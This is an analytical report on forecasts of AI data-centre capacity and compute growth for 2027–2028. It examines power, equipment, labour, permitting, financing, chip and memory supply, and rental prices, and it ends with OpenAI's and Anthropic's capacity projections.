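- Forty campuses at an advanced stage were due to deliver more than 24 GW in 2027. Most were more than half finished, with the outdoor cooling and electrical equipment already in place.
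- The largest US cloud and internet companies, often called hyperscalers, were starting more construction each quarter than ever before.
- Tenants had signed binding leases worth slightly under $1 trillion since January. The article's subtitle gives $1.3 trillion, without explaining the difference.

The article compares 50 GW with all the data-centre capacity the world had built up to 2024, but it probably leaves out many older and smaller data centres. The IEA's estimate of the electricity used by the world's data centres in 2024 works out at an average of 47 GW. Data centres use much less than their full capacity on average, so this implies a total capacity well above 47 GW. In its *Data Center Outlook*, the property firm JLL expects nearly 100 GW of additions to double the world's capacity between 2026 and 2030, which implies about 100 GW at the start of that period.

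SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its forecast to technology companies and investors, and the article advertises that data. Dramatic numbers attract customers, and outsiders can't check most of the site records. But those customers lose money if the data is wrong, and SemiAnalysis has predicted delays at several prominent sites. Its forecast for the capacity that North American hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in the six months to June, though this doesn't yet show that the forecast was right.

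The investor Brad Gerstner, of Altimeter, thought 43 GW was too aggressive and guessed about 25 GW, which he called a hunch. His estimate looks low. If a quarter of the capacity at the 40 advanced campuses slipped into 2028, roughly the share of projects that were late in 2025, those campuses would still deliver 18 GW. Several hundred other sites at an advanced stage would then have to add only 7 GW to reach 25 GW.

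But 50 GW is five sixths of the capacity under construction in October 2026, and builders planned to finish some of that in 2026 or after 2027. Sites that start later could fill part of the gap, but only if they can be built in little more than a year. If SemiAnalysis has counted the construction correctly, about 30 to 45 GW of powered buildings seems more likely than 25 or 50.

Other forecasters expect much less. JLL's figure averages about 20 GW a year, and TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) forecasts just over 100 GW in five years. The IEA's central case in April projected that data centres would use 465 terawatt-hours more electricity in 2030 than in 2025. If 50 GW of new capacity ran at 60% to 80% utilisation, it would use 260 to 350 terawatt-hours a year, more than half of that five-year increase.

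Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things. The IEA bases its projections on server shipments, while SemiAnalysis counts data-centre capacity, some of which may be unused until chips arrive. The IEA cites estimates that memory production could support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Data-centre capacity could therefore grow faster than the computing power installed in it.

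Much of the new capacity is also due late in 2027. In Epoch AI's June schedule, large sites were due to add about four fifths of that year's compute with specific dates in September or later. This included Google's Goodnight site in October, a QTS site in Cedar Rapids in November and two stages of Microsoft's Abilene expansion. A four-month delay would push all of this late capacity into 2028. Even if these sites open on time, they will mostly help train models that appear in 2028.

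### What is due in 2028

From mid-2024 the record for the power capacity of a single AI data centre doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* predicted in June that no site would have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that the record would return to its trend in late 2027 or early 2028. For the largest sites due to be complete in 2028, Epoch AI gives these planned sizes:

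| Site | Planned IT power |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2.26 GW |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1.93 GW |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1.75 GW |
| Meta Hyperion | 1.63 GW |

Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The dates may be less reliable, since SemiAnalysis doesn't expect the New Mexico site to have power until 2029.

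SemiAnalysis expects most speculative projects to open in 2028 or later, if they open at all. The 2028 total therefore depends much more than the 2027 total on projects that still needed permits, power or money in late 2026. JLL and TechInsights expect an average of about 20 GW a year through 2028, but they also expected about 20 GW for 2027, and far more now looks likely that year.

### Grid connections

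Connecting to the grid may take longer than any other step in building a new data centre. The IEA puts the wait at as long as five to ten years in many places, and Knuhtsen and colleagues put it at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. The grid operator has to study each request and may have to build new lines before making the connection. Speculative requests lengthen the queue. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 GW of projects of all kinds, including wind and solar farms, are stuck in such queues worldwide.

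Builders have found several ways to shorten the wait:

- They buy or lease land that already has a connection.
- They pay for the utility's expansion. Meta, for example, is paying the utility Entergy to build and run a power plant for its data centre.
- They agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. Operators can connect such customers sooner because they don't have to guarantee full supply at every hour.

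Buying connected land gets one company's data centre running sooner but adds no electricity to the system. The IEA estimates that flexible connections and better grid technology could allow up to 1,600 GW of the queued projects to connect in the near term. Grid operators can also discourage speculative connection requests. Texas now requires developers to pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and prove that they control their site, and speculative requests have begun to slow.

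### Turbines and on-site power

A developer can avoid the queue by generating its own electricity, usually from natural gas. Currence found that sites planning to generate at least some of their own power make up fewer than 10% of announced projects but nearly half of announced capacity. But *The IEA Weighs in* reports that developers had proposed 70 GW of on-site power and had only 5.6 GW under construction.

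Turbines are scarce. Orders rose by 70% in 2025, and a new customer may wait five years or more. On-site plants also need spare turbines to keep the data centre running during breakdowns, so developers have to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site uses. AI training can also change a site's power demand faster than any turbine can respond. In one case, demand jumped from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. Batteries can cover such swings, but they add to the cost.

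For these reasons, the IEA doubts that generating power on site is always faster than waiting for the grid. It expects on-site projects to cover only 6% to 13% of the growth in US data-centre capacity to 2030. SemiAnalysis, by contrast, reports that hyperscalers and AI companies are giving up on the grid "one by one". Both could be right about 2027 if the few companies that have already secured equipment run unusually large sites.

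### Transformers and other equipment

Data centres need transformers to convert grid electricity to a voltage they can use. The IEA puts the average wait for a transformer at two to three years. The Standard's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages*, citing Bloomberg, reports waits of up to five years, compared with 24 to 30 months before 2020. Both estimates exceed the 18 months or less in which companies prefer to complete an entire AI data centre.

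Long waits for transformers and switchgear don't have to delay a site if the developer orders early. Large companies now order this equipment while they are still planning a project, and many pay in advance to hold a place in the queue. Newcomers with less money wait longer. If a project is cancelled, the manufacturer gives its place to the next customer, so the factory doesn't sit idle.

Builders also buy from Chinese manufacturers. Semafor's *US data center buildout slows on supply hurdles* (2026) explains that American factories don't make enough of the parts, which leaves US projects exposed to trade disputes. New factories will help only slowly, because expanding production takes two to three years. Hitachi Energy announced an American plant in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028.

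### Construction labour

The effect of labour shortages is harder to measure than that of transformer shortages because there is no waiting list for workers. Labour shortages slow construction and cause missed deadlines, often alongside other problems. In Denton, Texas, Core Scientific planned to start delivering capacity to the cloud company CoreWeave in the first half of 2025, then moved its target for the full 250 MW to the end of the year. Satellite images from late October showed that several buildings still had no cooling equipment. The company blamed permits, the weather, construction problems and a redesign of Nvidia's hardware, and SemiAnalysis suspects that a transformer explosion contributed.

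Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* notes that hyperscalers are competing for the same skilled workers. At Abilene, companies offered high wages and housing on site. Companies are now turning to prefabricated sections, which a factory assembles and tests before a smaller crew connects them on site. Prefabrication helps most with electrical and cooling systems, which caused much of the delay in New Jersey. But the New Jersey project also relied heavily on it, and the first building still took more than twice as long as planned.

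### Local opposition and permits

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly every one (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

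These votes probably won't change the total for 2027 much, because the sites due that year mostly have their permits and are well into construction. They matter more for 2028 and later. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that bans mostly affected places where hardly anyone was building. Maine, for example, nearly passed the first statewide ban but had less than 5 MW planned. The November votes weaken that argument because they show that opposition is widespread and that developers can't count on finding another county that will accept them.

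Data-centre companies still usually respond to local opposition by moving to another site. Many hold land in several places and withdraw a proposal before a council can reject it. Some also try to win support by paying for public works. In Quincy, Washington, Microsoft put $31 million into a water-recycling plant and leases it to the city for $10 a year.

Opposition can delay a large project by years if the project can't relocate. The New Mexico campus that Oracle is building for OpenAI was to run on two gas-fired power plants, each just below the pollution level that would trigger stricter rules. State regulators thought the limits would be too hard to enforce. After receiving about 7,155 public comments, they extended their review and ordered a hearing. Oracle switched to cleaner fuel cells, which still needed a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and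 in May 2026 federal regulators began a full review of the route. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate of when the campus would first have power from 2027 to 2029. In June, Oracle still told investors it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027.

### The cost of 50 GW

A gigawatt of advanced AI capacity costs $40 to $50 billion, including its computers, according to the IEA. At that price, 50 GW would cost $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* puts hyperscalers' capital spending at about $437 billion in 2025 and $716 billion in 2026, and reports that many Wall Street estimates for 2027 exceed $850 billion. At the IEA's price, $850 billion would pay for about 17 to 21 GW.

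Other builders will add to this, including SpaceX, which aims to add 6 to 8 GW in 2027, and possibly more than 10 GW, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*. Some of the 50 GW will hold cheaper, conventional computers, and companies can spread the cost of a site over several years. Even so, SemiAnalysis's forecast is hard to reconcile with the lower end of Wall Street's spending estimates. SemiAnalysis's analysts expect much more spending, and they call SpaceX's implied spending of $300 to $500 billion in 2027 "on par" with what they expect from Amazon's cloud business and Google.

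Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). By late October, these four companies and Oracle had also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg figure reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The commitments support construction in 2027 and 2028, but they leave the companies less room to cut back if demand falls.

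For years the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres from what their businesses earned, but that is ending. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the five companies' combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. By late October the construction boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that they spent more on operations and investments than they took in. Companies in this position have to use savings, borrow or sell shares. Large technology companies had already issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025, according to the IEA.

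### What would make lenders stop

Lenders hadn't become a serious obstacle by the summer of 2026. In August, Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in compute. A developer can borrow against a long, binding lease because the tenant must pay whether or not it uses the building, but this protects the lender only as long as the tenant has the money. Many of these leases depend directly or indirectly on AI companies whose revenue has to keep growing very fast.

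A failed deal does not necessarily reduce capacity. OpenAI and Oracle discussed expanding their Abilene site from 1.2 GW to 2 GW but dropped the plan in early 2026, partly over financing and partly because OpenAI kept changing its forecasts of how much capacity it would need, according to Powerstack's *OpenAI's Texas pullback*. Microsoft later took over the expansion. Such takeovers would become rare if several large tenants cut their plans at once.

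If lenders pull back, the most likely reason is disappointing revenue from AI, which would affect many tenants at once. Higher interest rates could have a similar effect by making marginal projects unprofitable, and SemiAnalysis expects rates to rise because builders need so much capital. Falling share prices alone might not make lenders pull back. Between October 2025 and February 2026, smaller cloud companies lost almost all of their stock-market gains since March 2025, yet construction continued.

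A loss of confidence in 2027 would first reduce the number of data centres being started, so it would mostly affect capacity due in 2028 or later. It could also affect sites that were nearly finished, because computing equipment is installed last and makes up about two thirds of hyperscalers' spending. A company that ran short of credit could have a powered building but no money to buy the equipment.

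## Chips, memory and the price of compute

A powered building adds compute only once it is full of chips, and the amount depends on how many operations those chips perform per watt. Growth in compute is therefore growth in powered capacity multiplied by growth in operations per watt.

### From gigawatts to compute

An H100 equivalent is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. SpaceX's Colossus 2 gets about 1.18 million H100 equivalents from each gigawatt of IT power, and Amazon's New Carlisle, which uses different chips, gets about 0.79 million. If a company with one gigawatt of New Carlisle's chips adds one gigawatt of Colossus 2's, its power capacity doubles, but its average operations per watt rise by only 1.25x because the old chips keep running. Its total compute grows 2 × 1.25 = 2.5x.

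How much better new chips are depends on the measure. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, said in an August 2026 interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, that the chips being installed that year performed three to five times as well per watt as the previous generation. Epoch AI's data on earlier chips shows smaller gains in arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 did 1.8 times as many 8-bit operations per watt as its A100, and Google's TPU v6e did 2.8 times as many as its TPU v5e.

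In the same interview, Dylan Patel and his host used an estimate that one gigawatt of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, takes 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre (3 nm) logic, 6,000 of 5 nm logic and 170,000 of memory. A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips. At that rate, filling the 50 GW of buildings that SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2027 would take 2.75 million 3 nm wafers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them, produced about 1.28 million in 2025 for all uses, including phones and laptops. If there were chips for only 25 GW, the other 25 GW of buildings would add no compute.

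### How an accelerator is made

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic, but other companies manufacture them. Production starts with the logic wafer, which yields dozens of processors. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for advanced logic. Names such as 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm refer to successive generations of its manufacturing process, and a smaller number means a newer generation.

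Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply it with data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM by stacking ordinary memory chips (DRAM). According to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, more than a thousand wires run between one stack and the processor, too many for a normal circuit board. The last step, advanced packaging, therefore mounts the stacks and the processor on a thin connecting layer. TSMC does most of this packaging, using a method called CoWoS. It can pass some of the work to the packaging firms ASE and Amkor, and Intel offers an alternative.

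Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator goes on sale about ten weeks after TSMC finishes its logic wafer. Accelerators made from a wafer finished at the end of October 2027 would therefore not go on sale until 2028.

Of the three parts, packaging is also the quickest to expand. TSMC's capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and equipment for further expansion takes at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). Logic and memory take longer because a company has to build a cleanroom before installing any machines.

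### TSMC's plans

TSMC's revenue was $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, made up 66% of that and was the company's fastest-growing large business. In its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC raised its investment budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion. It said it would invest far more over the next three years than over the last three, but gave no figure. *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report by 张 on the October call, cites a Bloomberg survey in which analysts' forecasts of TSMC's 2027 investment average $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. By October, TSMC expected its 2026 revenue to grow by about 44% and had nearly 25 construction projects under way.

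Few of those projects will produce chips in time for 2027. TSMC says that a new process takes five to seven years from development to volume production. It can add capacity for an existing process much faster, and because nearly every major accelerator was moving to 3 nm in 2026, the new 3 nm factories matter most:

| New 3 nm factory | Volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
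| Arizona, second factory | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional factory | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

The dates come from TrendForce, a market research firm, and from 张's report. TSMC announced the additional Tainan factory in October 2026, so it expects to go from announcement to volume production in about a year and a half. It also brought forward the Arizona factory's schedule. In the meantime, it is converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm and moving some steps to factories with spare capacity.

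### Memory

Memory makers have already greatly expanded their HBM business. Micron put the HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and SK Hynix said HBM had reached 40% of its DRAM revenue by the end of 2024. Epoch AI used such statements to estimate that quarterly HBM sales rose from $2.5 billion in early 2024 to $11.2 billion in late 2025.

HBM takes up a much larger share of wafer area than of memory bits. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, estimates that a bit of HBM uses about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM, and that the newest version uses nearly four times as much. Makers therefore give up three or four bits of ordinary DRAM for each additional bit of HBM. The article's figures imply that HBM made up about 9% of the memory bits that customers wanted in 2026. At three to four times the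 area per bit, meeting that demand would take 22% to 28% of the wafers.

Each generation of accelerators also needs more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's Rubin carries 50% more than the first Blackwell chips, and the planned Rubin Ultra would carry roughly four times as much as Rubin. Nvidia wants this memory to run at speeds that the makers struggle to reach without discarding too many chips. As of March 2026, SK Hynix and Samsung were closer than Micron to meeting that requirement.

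Until recently, HBM was much more profitable than ordinary memory, so memory makers had a clear reason to switch production to it. The shortage has since raised the price of ordinary DRAM so much that its margins match or exceed those on existing HBM contracts. Chiam and colleagues expect that accelerator companies will have to pay more for additional HBM, and the increase should appear in the 2027 contracts.

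### Will chips replace buildings as the main shortage?

SemiAnalysis has changed its mind about the timing of a chip shortage. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues wrote that the industry was already "firmly in the silicon shortage phase". In October Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote only that memory and logic could "possibly" become the top constraint in 2027 and 2028.

The best evidence for the claim is that little 3 nm capacity remains for AI chips to take over. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI chips used just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and will use 86% in 2027. They expect that TSMC won't be able to fully meet demand for two years. TSMC's managers said in January that wafers, not electricity, were the main bottleneck for AI (Statementdog, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*). In June, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that customers wanted more than the company could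 supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

TSMC also says it foresees no bottleneck in its expansion plans. This is weaker evidence against a shortage than it sounds, because TSMC could expand on schedule and still make too few chips to meet demand.

Phone makers could give up more wafers if higher memory prices hurt their sales. But phones were due to use only 437,000 of the 3 nm wafers in 2026. A quarter of those would supply about 2 GW of Vera Rubin systems, and all of them about 8 GW. Phones can free up somewhat more memory. If shipments of consumer devices fell by 25%, the memory saved would equal nearly 80% of the HBM that customers wanted in 2026, measured in bits. Converting it to HBM, however, would yield only a quarter to a third as many bits. SemiAnalysis expects shipments to fall by 10% to 15%, which the makers have probably planned for.

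Packaging is less likely to limit the supply of compute. TSMC said in July that packaging capacity was still short, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, but Chen reports industry rumours that it will reach 200,000 wafers a month or more in 2027, about twice what Epoch AI assumes for the end of 2026. Chiam and colleagues think TSMC sizes its packaging lines to match its supply of logic wafers.

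TSMC's 3 nm output gives a rough idea of how many gigawatts of chips could be supplied in 2027. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC made about 400,000 of these wafers. At that rate, with 86% going to AI, a year's output would be enough for 25 GW of Vera Rubin systems. Output has risen since. In the second quarter of 2026, 3 nm wafers brought in 30% of TSMC's wafer revenue, or at most $12.1 billion. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 per wafer, that is at most 600,000 wafers, enough for about 38 GW a year. The new factories will add to this in 2027, and so will accelerators made with other processes. But memory supply could limit the total to the 25 GW of AI servers a year that the IEA cites.

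Builders will probably deliver between 30 and 45 GW in 2027, not all of it for AI, so the limits set by chips and buildings are close together. A chip shortage is a real possibility that year, particularly in memory, but even modest construction delays would keep buildings the tighter constraint. SemiAnalysis's claim is most convincing if its forecast of 50 GW comes true.

### Rental prices in 2026

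Old chips normally get cheaper to rent when better ones appear, but the H100, which went on sale in 2022, became more expensive in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that spring that the price of a one-year rental had risen by 40%, as agents such as Claude Code and freely available models both increased demand. According to *H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour*, the rise began in October 2025 and brought the price to about $2.35 an hour.

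Renting an H100 without a long contract costs $2 to $12 an hour, with one estimate of the median at $3.39, according to Narahari (2026) in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, an article for a company that rents out chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* is wider and compares posted prices at 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest chips and from $1.35 to $1.60 for the generation that includes the H100, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for even older chips. The figures for the newest chips overstate the change, because Nvidia had only just begun to ship its B200 in late 2024 and expensive chips joined the group later.

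The largest buyers pay more than the prices in these indexes when they need capacity immediately. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or about $11 an hour per chip, roughly double the spot price. Dylan Patel puts the usual price of a megawatt at $10 to $15 million a year and SpaceX's price at $25 to $40 million. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the usual price is $0.96 to $1.45 an hour per H100 equivalent, which is less than the cost of renting an actual H100. The hourly price of old chips is therefore a poor guide to what the big AI companies pay for compute.

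### The argument for a tenfold rise

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Dylan Patel (no relation), argues in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* that these increases could be the start of much larger ones.

Patel points out that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, while the compute of leading AI companies has only tripled each year. If both trends continue, each unit of compute has to bring in 3.3 times as much money as the year before. A company could use more of its compute to serve customers, but it would then have less for training. It could also raise its profit margins, but Anthropic's margin on its best model is probably already above 80%. If the price of compute stayed the same, costs would fall from 20% of revenue to 6% within a year, raising the margin to 94%. Patel doubts that a company could keep such a margin against competitors, so he expects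 much of the extra money to go to whoever owns the chips.

He then asks what a chip would be worth if it could do a whole job. At current salaries, an H100 running an AI software engineer as good as a human should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the spot price he gives. As AI labour becomes more valuable, every company that can sell it will bid for chips, and chip prices will rise towards what the labour earns.

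High prices normally attract more supply, but chip production responds slowly. Patel divides the threefold growth in compute into 1.4x a year from better chips, 1.2x from new factories and 1.8x from taking advanced wafers away from other products. Almost no more wafers can be taken from other products, and new factories depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, using mirrors from Carl Zeiss. Dylan Patel expects about 100 machines a year by 2030, and says that suppliers this far from the final customer take years to believe in the demand. The two men estimate that $6 billion of factory investment could support an extra gigawatt of chips every year, and that a gigawatt might earn an AI company $50 to $100 billion a year. Dylan Patel still doesn't expect a faster expansion before 2029.

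Dwarkesh Patel raises a 1980 bet as an objection to his own argument. The biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a basket of metals would get more expensive over the decade, and lost because people found substitutes and new supplies. Patel thinks compute is harder to replace than a metal.

A more serious problem is that the price of compute depends on what one more AI worker is worth, which could be far below today's salary once there are many of them. The world had about 15 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2026. If each ran an AI engineer around the clock, they would do the work of 63 million people on 40-hour weeks. Patel replies that skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run, but admits that this may not hold for such a large and sudden change.

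A simple model shows what his argument needs. Let $K$ be the number of chips, $A$ the number of AI workers that each can run, and $w$ the value of one more worker. The price of a chip's time is then

$$p = A\,w, \qquad w \propto (AK)^{-1/\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is how strongly demand for AI labour responds to a lower price. Suppose that chips and workers per chip both triple in a year, so there are nine times as many workers. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, the price of compute falls by two thirds. If it is 2, the price stays the same, and if it is 4, the price rises 1.7x. Compute gets dearer only if employers find a great deal more for AI workers to do as they get cheaper. This leaves out the jump in value when a model first becomes able to do a job, which is the strongest part of Patel's case. But one of his readers suggested that the jump might not last, and that a chip worth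 $250,000 a year at first could soon be worth $50,000. Outside software, work such as drug development still has to wait for trials on people.

Dylan Patel expects most compute to sell for less than $20 million a megawatt even at the end of 2027, because developers usually have to sign a contract with a customer before they can borrow the money to build. SpaceX could charge more because it had built first and had chips ready. Patel thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 to $50 million a megawatt to get 70% of the new compute in 2028. That would be two to four times the usual price in 2026, so a tenfold rise by the end of 2028 looks unlikely without a much larger jump in what AI can do.

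The companies that make the scarce parts will also want a share. Dylan Patel says memory makers have raised prices very quickly, while TSMC has raised them slowly. But Chen (2026) says in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that TSMC has become more open about its bargaining power.

### Growth in the world's AI compute

The world's total AI compute has grown by about 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that it tripled in 2025, and it reached 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The compute installed that year was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024, less than the threefold increase needed to keep the total tripling, so growth had slowed slightly by the end of 2025.

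If installations grew another 2.7x in 2026, they added about 27 million H100 equivalents and brought the total to 42 million, 2.8 times what it was a year earlier. The table shows how much the total would then grow in 2027, starting from the efficiency of Colossus 2 and assuming that nobody retires old chips.

| AI chips installed in 2027 | New chips 1.4x as efficient | New chips 2x as efficient |
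|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | 2.0x | 2.4x |
| 35 GW | 2.4x | 3.0x |
| 50 GW | 3.0x | 3.8x |

The outcome in the bottom row requires both the buildings and the chips to arrive in full. The supply of 3 nm wafers and the likely pace of construction make the upper two rows more likely, so the world's AI compute will probably grow 2x to 3x in 2027, compared with an average of 3.3x a year since 2022.

Growth is likely to slow further in 2028, once most advanced wafers already go to AI chips. Yearly installations would then grow only about 1.7x, with better chips contributing 1.4x and new factories 1.2x. If 2027 resembles the 35 GW row with the smaller efficiency gain, the total would grow about 2.0x in 2028. Dylan Patel expects faster growth, with the world adding 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028. Even then, if efficiency rises 1.4x a year, the total would grow 3.0x in 2027 and 2.3x in 2028.

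## How much new compute reaches research and training

The world's AI compute will probably grow 2x to 3x in 2027, but much of the new compute will go to companies that don't build the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, used about 20% to 30% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). With Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory included, the share was probably still below half. So for a few years, a leading developer can increase its compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. How much that speeds up progress depends on how the developer uses the chips.

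### Research, training and serving

Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's 2024 compute spending included $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research, with the research figure spread over several years. About 70% of the total therefore went to research and development (R&D), which covers experiments and training runs. In 2025 the split between R&D and serving customers was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

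OpenAI's total compute grew about 4.5x during 2025, from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100 equivalents. If OpenAI split its chips between R&D and serving in the same proportions as its spending, its R&D compute grew only about 3.3x, because serving took a larger share of the total.

Most R&D compute goes to experiments. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai and found that final training runs took a small fraction of R&D compute at all three. At MiniMax the share was about 12%, excluding its Hailuo models, which is close to OpenAI's share. This casts further doubt on Whitfill and Wu's single figure for research compute, a third of what OpenAI spent on training, because much of the spending described as training in the press reports must have gone to experiments.

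Anthropic's compute spending has shifted away from serving customers, the opposite of OpenAI's shift. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion, or 40% of the total, on serving, according to Epoch AI. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.9 billion on compute, less than a third of it on serving, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If nearly all of the rest was R&D, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on R&D compute in six months, almost three times the 2025 rate.

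That is some evidence for Tadepalli's argument that extra experiment compute explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. It is inconclusive because the $6 billion also includes training runs, and compute prices rose in the same months.

Anthropic has published a finer breakdown for one week, 13 to 20 July 2026, when safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute and AI-driven research about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). One week can't show a trend, but later figures could show whether AI agents are taking compute from human researchers' projects. Anthropic tracks compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It expects its figures to change if AI companies agree to slow down.

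### How customers affect research compute

Customers compete with researchers for chips. In April 2026 record investment wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). In May Epoch AI estimated, in an article listed on its *AI scaling* page, that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Running models more efficiently eases the pressure. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6x, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so each unit of compute could handle about 1.8 times as much agent work.

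Revenue from customers also funds research. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, according to InterCapital, and the company spent much of the money on renting more chips.

Which effect is larger depends on how much revenue each dollar of serving compute brings in. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI earned about $6 billion between August and December 2025 and spent $4 billion on serving compute, or $1.50 of revenue per dollar of serving compute. Anthropic earned at least $3.90 per dollar in the first half of 2026, counting only its second-quarter revenue.

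Suppose a company earns $m$ dollars for each dollar of serving compute and spends a fraction $f$ of its revenue on compute of all kinds. The share of compute left for R&D is then

$$1 - \frac{1}{m f}$$

Anthropic's compute costs were 58% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). If $m$ is 5, R&D gets 66% of the compute. If competitors force prices down until $m$ is 3, R&D gets only 43%, unless the company borrows more or raises money from investors. A price war could therefore slow a company's research even while its total compute was growing quickly.

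Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said the company has set a minimum amount of compute for developing models and will keep to it even if serving customers becomes harder, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Sozai's transcript page for the same interview adds that Anthropic can use its Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips interchangeably for model development, internal work and customers. As AI makes Anthropic's researchers faster, experiments become a more valuable use of those chips, so the company has a reason to keep or even raise that minimum.

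### Contracts and projections for 2027 and 2028

OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 GW of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Outside forecasters expect both OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026. OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, for which Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an illustrative figure.

The most specific figures for Anthropic in later years come from Broadcom, which supplies it with Google-designed chips. Broadcom told investors to expect demand from Anthropic of 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028, according to 22V Research (2026). The table treats these as yearly additions and leaves out Anthropic's other suppliers.

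| Company | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW | 5–6 GW | about 12 GW | no figure |
| Growth in power | | 2.6–3.2x | 2.0–2.4x | |
| Anthropic | 1.4 GW | 5–6 GW | 10–11 GW | 20–21 GW |
| Growth in power | | 3.6–4.3x | 1.8–2.0x | 1.9–2.0x |

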